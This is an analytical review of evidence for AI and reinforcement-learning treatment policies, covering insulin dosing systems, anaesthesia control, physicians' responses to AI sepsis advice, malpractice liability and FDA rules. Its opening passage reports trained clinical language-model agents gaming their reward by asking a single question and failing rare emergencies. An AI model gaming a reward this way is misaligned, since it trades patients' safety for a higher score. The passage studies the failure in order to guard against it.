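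An agent can also earn a high average reward with a bad procedure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (November 2026), Murphy and Saenz trained a small medical language model on simulated cases. The model had to ask for findings one at a time and then choose an action, such as changing a dose or starting emergency treatment. The reward depended only on the final action and a penalty for each question. Training often raised the average reward, but many of the trained agents stopped after one question, or chose actions that suited common cases and failed in rare emergencies.

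Suppose that a correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each question deducts 0.05. An agent that asks four questions and is always right averages 0.80. An agent that asks one question and is right in 98 cases out of 100, but misses the only two emergencies, averages 0.93. Even if each missed emergency scored −5, the second agent would still average more, at 0.83. If unnecessary emergency treatment loses few points, an agent can also score well by recommending it for nearly everyone with worrying symptoms.

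Murphy and Saenz got better results on the diagnostic task by also rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. When this reward was too large, agents asked too many questions. The task's test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to show how reliable any of the agents would be in emergencies.

### RL-DITR

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed RL-DITR, a learned policy that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and then used it with patients. They developed it on the records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, dividing each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

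RL-DITR combines a patient model with a policy. The patient model is a neural network that summarizes the patient's history as a state. Given a dose, it predicts the next state, the glucose level and the reward. The policy then chooses the next dose from the predicted state, and seven such steps simulate a day. The system compares several simulated plans and recommends the one with the highest predicted reward.

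Because the patient model comes from records, confounding by indication could make large insulin doses look ineffective. This problem is probably milder than in sepsis, because doctors adjust insulin mainly in response to glucose, which is in the records. The model's accuracy is a bigger worry, because its predictions for the following day were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, while the whole target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. If it predicts a safe 6.0 mmol/L and the true value is lower by the average error, the patient is on the edge of hypoglycaemia.

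For a glucose level b in mg/dL, the reward is

reward = 1 − 10 [1.509 ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]² / 7.75

with a minimum of −1, and it is always −1 when b is below 70. (The paper prints one bracket in a different place, which would make the reward −1 at every level. This is the standard arrangement of the same constants.)

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Glucose (mmol/L) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.7 | −1 |
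| 69 | 3.8 | −1 |
| 70 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 112 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 180 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 219 or more | 12.2 or more | −1 |

RL-DITR gives the same score, −1, to a glucose reading of 69, which is a mild low that a glass of juice would fix, and a reading of 30, which can kill. A reading of 220, which is undesirable but rarely urgent, also scores −1. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) advises against relying on large negative rewards alone to rule out unacceptable treatment, because a learner can offset them with gains elsewhere. The penalty in RL-DITR isn't even large, so safety depends on other parts of the system.

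One of those parts keeps the doses close to what doctors prescribed. Training minimizes

L = L₁ + ε₁L₂ + ε₂L₃

Minimizing L₁ makes recorded doses more likely if good glucose readings followed them. Minimizing L₂ does the same for doses tried in the patient model. L₃ grows with the difference between the recommended dose and the one the doctor gave. The weights ε₁ and ε₂ set how much L₂ and L₃ count. L₃ has a similar effect to the conservative learning in the ventilator policies.

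The policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units in one test set and 1.20 in another. This difference only measures how closely the policy imitates doctors, though Wang and colleagues present it as evidence of superior dosing. A policy that copied every dose would have an error of zero but would not improve treatment.

### Comparison with junior and senior doctors

Wang and colleagues next asked 15 doctors to recommend doses for 40 past patients. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience, agreed on a reference dose for each of 226 injections.

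| | Years of experience | Average difference from the specialists' dose |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 1–3 | 1.46 units |
| Intermediate doctors | 4–7 | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | – | 1.18 units |
| Senior doctors | 8–20 | 0.95 units |

RL-DITR could be useful on wards without a diabetes specialist if these results hold up elsewhere. But all three specialists came from Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training records. If that hospital has its own dosing habits, a system that learned them would seem more accurate than doctors who hadn't.

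In a separate test, the specialists compared the system's plans with those of the treating doctors at a hospital that hadn't contributed to the training. Without knowing which plan was which, they preferred the system's in 64.2% of cases, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. This is better evidence, because the specialists could prefer a plan that didn't resemble their own doses. It still measures expert opinion, since no patient received both plans.

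### Sixteen patients and no control group

Between June and October 2022, 16 patients at Zhongshan Hospital received insulin under RL-DITR's guidance for up to five days. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average finger-prick glucose | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
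| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, which the team defined as a finger-prick reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help.

The patients' glucose clearly improved, but they were in hospital to get it under control, with standard meals and seven finger-prick tests a day. Their other diabetes drugs stayed the same, so changes to those drugs can't explain the improvement. However, when Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, which is how much it fell in the trial. By that estimate, the patients might have done equally well without RL-DITR.

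The trial's small size also limits its safety results. If 17% of such patients had severe hypoglycaemia under the system, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 16. A trial like this can show that the software works with live hospital records, that doctors are willing to use it, and that it doesn't often cause serious harm under close supervision, but not that it doses insulin better than doctors do.

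### Later trials with control groups

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a different system, iNCDSS, in a randomised trial of 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals, including Zhongshan (*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe its dosing model as a large set of decision trees trained on 38,406 recorded insulin doses (*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*). The model doesn't use reinforcement learning.

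For five days, one group received insulin doses that iNCDSS chose and doctors checked every morning, and the other received doses chosen by senior specialists. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the specialists. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the system "noninferior" if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, and it did. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with low glucose, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

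In an earlier study of the same system, Chen and colleagues gave iNCDSS doses to 23 patients, and average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. The study had no control group, so it couldn't show how much of that fall was due to the system. In the randomised trial, average sensor glucose was only about 0.25 mmol/L lower with iNCDSS than with the specialists, a difference that chance could explain. Matching senior specialists is still a good result for software, especially if it can do the same on wards that have none. The trial didn't test that, because it took place on specialist wards.

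Trials outside hospitals have found larger benefits. University of Virginia's *New CDT algorithm can better manage type 2 diabetes study finds* (2026) describes a 16-week randomised trial with 30 participants. Those who got weekly dose recommendations from an algorithm increased their time in the target range from 54.1% to 75.3%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) reports an increase from 50.2% to 55.3% for people who adjusted their own doses by self-monitoring. The difference is impressive for such a small trial, but the trial compared the algorithm with self-management rather than with specialists. The algorithm's users also had a continuous glucose monitor, which may account for part of the benefit.

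Automated pumps that adjust insulin from sensor readings have also improved glucose control in type 2 diabetes. HCPLive (2026) reports a randomised trial in which HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with a pump and 0.3 without one. Neither report describes the technology as reinforcement learning.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found seven randomised trials in a search up to July 2026. The systems included dose calculators, a conversational assistant and neural networks that control pumps. One of the networks was a compact replacement for an existing controller, and 99% of its small doses were nearly identical to the original's. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests that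 machine learning may be more useful in the near term for making proven controllers efficient than for replacing them.

A search found no randomised trial of RL-DITR. Controlled trials now provide reasonable evidence for insulin software, but mostly for other methods, and iNCDSS learned to reproduce doctors' doses. These trials provide little evidence on whether a policy that departs from practice would be better.

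### Propofol in human volunteers

Anaesthesia is an earlier example of direct testing. Propofol is an intravenous drug that makes people unconscious within about a minute and wears off quickly. The bispectral index measures its effect by converting brain waves into a number from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). A controller can therefore adjust the dose many times in one session, observing the response each time.

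Moore, Panousis and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, used a reinforcement-learning controller to give propofol to volunteers. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) credits Moore with the first use of reinforcement learning in a system of this kind. The task is hard because people respond differently to the drug and the index used to measure its effect is imperfect. The response also lags behind the dose, so a controller that ignores the delay will keep adding propofol after the patient has had enough.

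The controller was accurate and stable compared with published results for other controllers. Moore and colleagues could measure this directly, by how far the index was from its target. But the published results come from other people under other conditions, so they are a weaker comparison than a randomised control group. In a fuller account from 2014, Moore and colleagues call for more rigorous clinical studies.

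A policy can also hold the index steady without giving a good anaesthetic. Surgery adds pain, blood loss and other drugs, and the patient's recovery matters more than a steady index. Fast feedback lets researchers test whether a policy achieves its immediate target, but it is much less useful for judging whether the target is the right one. Similarly, five days of good glucose readings can't show whether a patient on insulin will avoid kidney disease ten years later.

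### Silent running, supervised advice, randomised trials and monitoring

Zhao's evidence ladder has six rungs: the design of the problem, what the data can support, the estimated value of the policy, whether that estimate survives changes in the assumptions, testing in live care, and monitoring after launch. Zhao argues that a policy should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. A controller that injects a drug automatically therefore needs more testing than one that suggests a dose to a doctor.

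Testing in live care can start with silent running, where doctors don't see the system's advice, as in the IntelliLung ventilator study. This can reveal missing measurements, delayed results and obviously dangerous recommendations without risk to patients. With a system like RL-DITR, researchers could also enter the dose the doctor actually gave and compare the predicted glucose with the next reading. Silent running can't show how patients would respond to the system's own doses, because if the policy recommends 12 units and the doctor gives 8, the next reading reflects the 8 units.

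The next step is supervised advice, as in RL-DITR's 16-patient trial. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers such small early studies. Researchers who follow it describe who used the system and how, how often users followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the software changed during the study. This makes it easier for readers to tell whether the system is useful, though a study can follow the guideline fully and still find that it isn't.

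Rejected advice is especially important at this stage because, as Zhao points out, the study tests the software and doctor together. Suppose a system recommends 100 doses, 5 of which would cause severe hypoglycaemia, and doctors reject 4 of those 5. The study would record one case, but the same software might cause three or four on a busy ward with less experienced staff. Doctors rejected about 10% of RL-DITR's recommendations and 8 of iNCDSS's 760, so researchers should report what those doses were and what the doctors gave instead.

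A randomised trial can then show whether patients do better with the system than without it. Glucose trials need far fewer patients than trials that count deaths, because each patient supplies days of continuous measurements. But small improvements still require large trials to detect. If the 2.7-point difference in Ying and colleagues' trial is real, a new trial would need about 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. A policy that stays close to doctors' doses will probably produce differences of about that size or smaller.

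Zhao recommends monitoring a system's recommended doses after launch, along with how often doctors override them, how different groups of patients fare, and whether the quality of the data has changed. If a hospital starts using a new diabetes drug that lowers glucose, for example, insulin doses that were safe in the old records could be too high. Retraining the system on newer records can cause a different problem if doctors have been accepting nearly all of its doses, because those records will largely contain its own past advice. The updated system would then appear to agree closely with doctors, even if both were repeating the same mistake.

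## What physicians do with advice that departs from their practice

In the insulin trials, doctors could reject any dose the software recommended. Off-policy evaluation leaves this step out and estimates the value of a policy that doctors always obey. In a hospital, the policy that reaches the patient is a joint one:

π_joint(a|s) = Σ π_e(m|s) h(a|s, m)

Here π_e(m|s) is the probability that the software recommends treatment m in state s, and h(a|s, m) is the probability that a doctor who sees this recommendation gives treatment a. The sum is over all possible recommendations.

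Suppose doctors would normally give fluid to a certain kind of patient, 80% of whom survive. The software recommends a vasopressor instead, which would raise survival to 84%. Doctors who see the advice follow it for 40% of patients, still give fluid to 40%, and give large doses of both to the other 20%, of whom 76% survive. Overall survival is then 80.8%, a gain of 0.8 points instead of 4. One patient in five also gets a treatment that neither the software nor an unaided doctor would have chosen.

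### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians work through four sepsis cases while thinking aloud. The researchers had rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer Boston records and looked for moments when its advice differed from what doctors had usually done. The clinicians got no advice in the first case and a recommendation in each of the next three, first as plain text, then with a chart of the measurements that defined the patient's state, and finally with a ranking of five possible treatments.

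Of the 24 clinicians, seven ignored the advice throughout. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either accepted all of it or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the vasopressor but add some fluid, or agree with the plan but first wait an hour or two to see whether fluid worked.

Some of the resistance came from clinicians' reliance on guidelines. Eight expected the software to repeat standard practice, and one objected that "We never jump straight to vasopressors", though the AI Clinician tends to recommend roughly that. Other objections were more about the software's design. Its dose ranges included 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient further, for instance by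 raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. This is a good reason to override a recommendation, because the software lacked that information.

When clinicians saw the advice, their choices fully matched it about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they didn't see it. If following the advice lowered a patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points, this increase in matching would lower overall mortality by only 0.36 points. A trial would need more than 100 times as many patients to detect that reduction as to detect the full 4 points.

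These percentages are rough, since there were only 24 decisions for each version of the advice. The test was also milder than the researchers intended, because in two of the four cases the software recommended the same changes that most of the study's senior physicians chose without it.

The charts made clinicians rate the software as more useful, but neither the charts nor the rankings had a clear effect on how often clinicians followed its advice.

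### Explanations and unsafe doses

Researchers at Imperial College London, including developers of the AI Clinician, tested explanations on a larger group. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 sepsis cases. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

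| Information shown | Average change in fluid (ml an hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the changes in the two AI rows were statistically significant. The figures count increases and decreases alike, so they don't show how far doctors moved towards the advice. Ordinary variation between doctors would also produce some change even if the advice had no effect. But the explanation clearly added little. Doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict whether they followed the advice.

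Some doctors complained that the measurements in the explanation made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here, because if a learner finds a real pattern that doctors don't know about, an accurate explanation of it will probably look wrong to them.

The same group then built a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients. The researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves, making it safe for four patients and dangerous for two. One dangerous recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Physicians chose doses before and after seeing the advice, and also said whether they would stop a machine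 that was about to give the recommended dose.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which is unfair, because physicians also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. These attempts persuaded two physicians, both junior, to let an unsafe dose through.

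In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704). They looked only slightly more at each explanation (94 compared with 75), a difference that chance could explain, though the study was too small to rule out a real one. They didn't return to the patient's chart or monitor noticeably more often. Perhaps they could see that the dose was wrong and didn't need to find out why.

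That works for the extreme errors the researchers chose, but it could also reject a real discovery, as the physiological checks on sepsis policies could. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors will have to tell new and better recommendations from harmful ones, but their experiment didn't include any new and better recommendations.

### Good advice overall, worse advice in complex cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports on both the quality of a model's advice and what physicians did with it. For each four-hour period of a patient's stay, the model finds the 100 most similar periods in the records of 21,065 earlier patients, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It doesn't use reinforcement learning. The 12 possible treatments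 combine four options for fluid (including drugs that remove it) with three for vasopressors.

This method has the advantage that a physician can understand it in a minute. But when 100 periods are divided among as many as 12 treatments, some treatments have few examples, and confounding by indication could make giving less treatment look safest. The paper's sample screen shows a recommendation to stop fluid and wean the patient off all vasopressors. This may have been right for that patient, but confounding would produce the same kind of advice.

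When the model was tested on another 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling, its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Survival scored +15 and death −15, so if the gain came entirely from survival, it would mean about one fewer death for every ten patients, which is too large an effect to accept without a trial.

The more interesting result comes from dividing the patients by four measures of how complex their cases were.

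| Patients with | Number | Model's value minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Difference from all other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different plausible treatments | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
| Abnormal results in at least five categories | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| Four or more plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
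| SOFA score of 10 or more | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

The model was not significantly worse than the clinicians in any of these groups, but its advantage fell significantly in the first two. Severe illness alone doesn't seem to explain the fall, because the model did about as well in patients with high SOFA scores as in everyone else. It agreed with the doctors' vasopressor decision 90.5% of the time overall, but only 74.6% in complex cases with four or more plausible treatments. So the model disagreed with doctors most often in a group where its advice was probably less reliable.

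### An experiment with 228 physicians

Sivaraman and colleagues then chose six complex cases and recruited critical care physicians in the United States, 228 of whom completed the study. Each physician treated four to six of these patients, one of them without advice. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each patient without seeing the model's advice. A decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a treatment with the patient's highest rating.

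| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have reached by obeying it, but physicians who ignored the advice would also have beaten that figure. The fairer comparison is with unaided physicians, who reached 47.1%, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The originally planned analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, found a smaller advantage over unaided physicians (odds ratio 1.22, 0.89 to 1.67). The single recommendation was significantly better only than the list of options to avoid.

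The advice still influenced physicians. Those who saw it chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians treating the same patients. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice, which suggests that some physicians followed the software when they shouldn't have.

Others changed the advice slightly. For example, if the model recommended half a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid and add one vasopressor, which is one step away on the grid of treatments. When the advice was good, physicians who received it chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians (21.3% compared with 48.7%), partly because more of them took the advice as it stood. When the advice was poor, they chose neighbouring treatments more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%, p = 0.09), and these were much more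 likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Physicians tended to accept the advice on fluid and adjust the vasopressor.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Seven participants, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote something to that effect. But the researchers added this part of the analysis after collecting the data, and the result may depend on the six cases. Moving partway towards a poor recommendation would help if the best treatment happened to be close to it, but would make the decision worse if the best treatment was in the opposite direction.

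If the model had found a better treatment that the five experts didn't recognise, the experiment would also have counted any physician who followed it as wrong. The results are therefore better evidence of how physicians handle bad advice than of how much good advice they reject.

### Liability when the patient is harmed

A physician deciding whether to follow an unusual recommendation may also worry about a lawsuit. In an American malpractice case, the usual question is whether the physician gave the care that a reasonable or typical physician would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in a 2019 legal analysis that a physician who accepts non-standard advice from AI therefore runs a greater legal risk if the patient comes to harm (recounted in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). A physician who accepted this argument would follow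 the software only when it agreed with usual practice, and the patient would lose the benefit of any correct departure.

Tobia and colleagues tested whether potential jurors think this way. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from 1,356. Most of the people they excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. She came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

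In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They surveyed German physicians as well as the public because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
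|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

*The paper prints 60.07, an obvious misprint.

Rejecting non-standard advice and giving the usual dose did not protect the physician in any of the four groups. In the first experiment, accepting the advice looked slightly more reasonable. In the later ones, the two choices scored about the same. The researchers call them "equivalent", but their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, so a modest preference for either choice remains possible.

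These results weaken the legal argument against following unusual advice, at least for software that a hospital has formally adopted. They are less reassuring for a policy like the AI Clinician, which has no approval and no trial showing a benefit, and a real jury would hear experts argue about those gaps. Everyone in the experiments also knew that the physician's choice had caused the harm, but when a patient with septic shock dies after standard care, nobody can tell whether the rejected dose would have saved them. A lawsuit over a missed benefit therefore seems less likely than one over an unusual treatment.

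*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument applies at least as well to a dosing policy, whose faults may lie in time windows and rewards that a doctor never sees.

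### What a physician must be able to review

American law treats some software that advises doctors as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws the line. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes how the FDA intends to apply the law. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions:

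- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

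For the last condition, the FDA recommends telling the physician what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The physician should also get a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it was developed from and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing or unexpected measurement.

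A learned policy for sepsis would almost certainly fail the fourth condition. The FDA says that software for urgent decisions can't meet it, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and starting a vasopressor in septic shock is plainly urgent. The FDA also warns that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

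Insulin dosing on a ward is often less urgent, and a system that uses separate finger-prick results might meet the first condition. But a system that recommends a specific dose fails the third. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception will rarely cover a policy that departs from practice, since doctors already consider some other treatment appropriate.

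Software that fails these conditions counts as a device, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before anyone sells it. That seems right for a policy that gives unusual advice about urgent treatment. A physician can learn that the policy came from Boston records and notice that today's patient has a condition the data lacked, but can't work out at the bedside whether an unfamiliar dose saves lives. Results from clinical studies would be the most useful item on the FDA's list, but the AI Clinician and OVISS don't have them yet.

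The experiment on 228 physicians also gives some reason to question the third condition. The FDA accepts a list of options more readily than a single instruction because it reasonably assumes that a list leaves more room for judgement. Yet physicians who saw several options did no better than unaided ones, and some found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw a list of options to consider, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). This is a reason to test how software presents its advice, but it is not enough to justify rewriting the rule.

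The rules are still changing. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to finalise separate guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year. In the European Union, a July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

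### Too much override or too much deference

A patient may miss a benefit because physicians override a correct departure, or suffer harm because they defer to a wrong one. Which risk is greater depends on how often the policy is right when it departs from practice, and on whether physicians can recognize when it is right.

Suppose a policy makes 100 unusual recommendations, each for a different patient. Thirty are right and would each lower the patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points. The other 70 are wrong and would each raise it by 2 points.

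| How physicians respond | Expected deaths compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Follow everything | 0.8 more |
| Follow half at random | 0.4 more |
| Follow 71% of the right advice and 17% of the wrong | 0.2 fewer |
| Follow only the right advice | 0.6 fewer |

The third row uses the rates at which physicians in the simulated ward let safe and unsafe doses through. Their judgement turns a harmful policy into a slightly helpful one, but two-thirds of the possible benefit is lost. This estimate is optimistic, because the unsafe doses in that experiment were extreme and the safe ones were not discoveries. In the experiment on 228 physicians, poor advice drew them to the exact treatment it recommended about as strongly as good advice did. When physicians can't tell good advice from poor, their caution only reduces the policy's effect, whether good or bad, as in the second row.

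If 70 of the 100 recommendations were right instead of 30, following all of them would prevent 0.8 deaths and following half would prevent only 0.4, so physicians' caution would lead to avoidable deaths. Nobody knows which case applies to the sepsis policies, and the estimates from old records are too weak to settle the question. Until a trial settles it, deferring to the policies is more dangerous than being cautious, because the results of usual care are known.

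After a successful trial, a physician would need a better reason to override the policy than finding its advice strange. An ultrasound showing that the heart can't cope with more fluid would be a good reason, and so would a family's decision to stop treatment, because the software may have no record of either. If physicians wrote down their reasons, researchers could compare them with the patients' outcomes and find out which overrides had helped.
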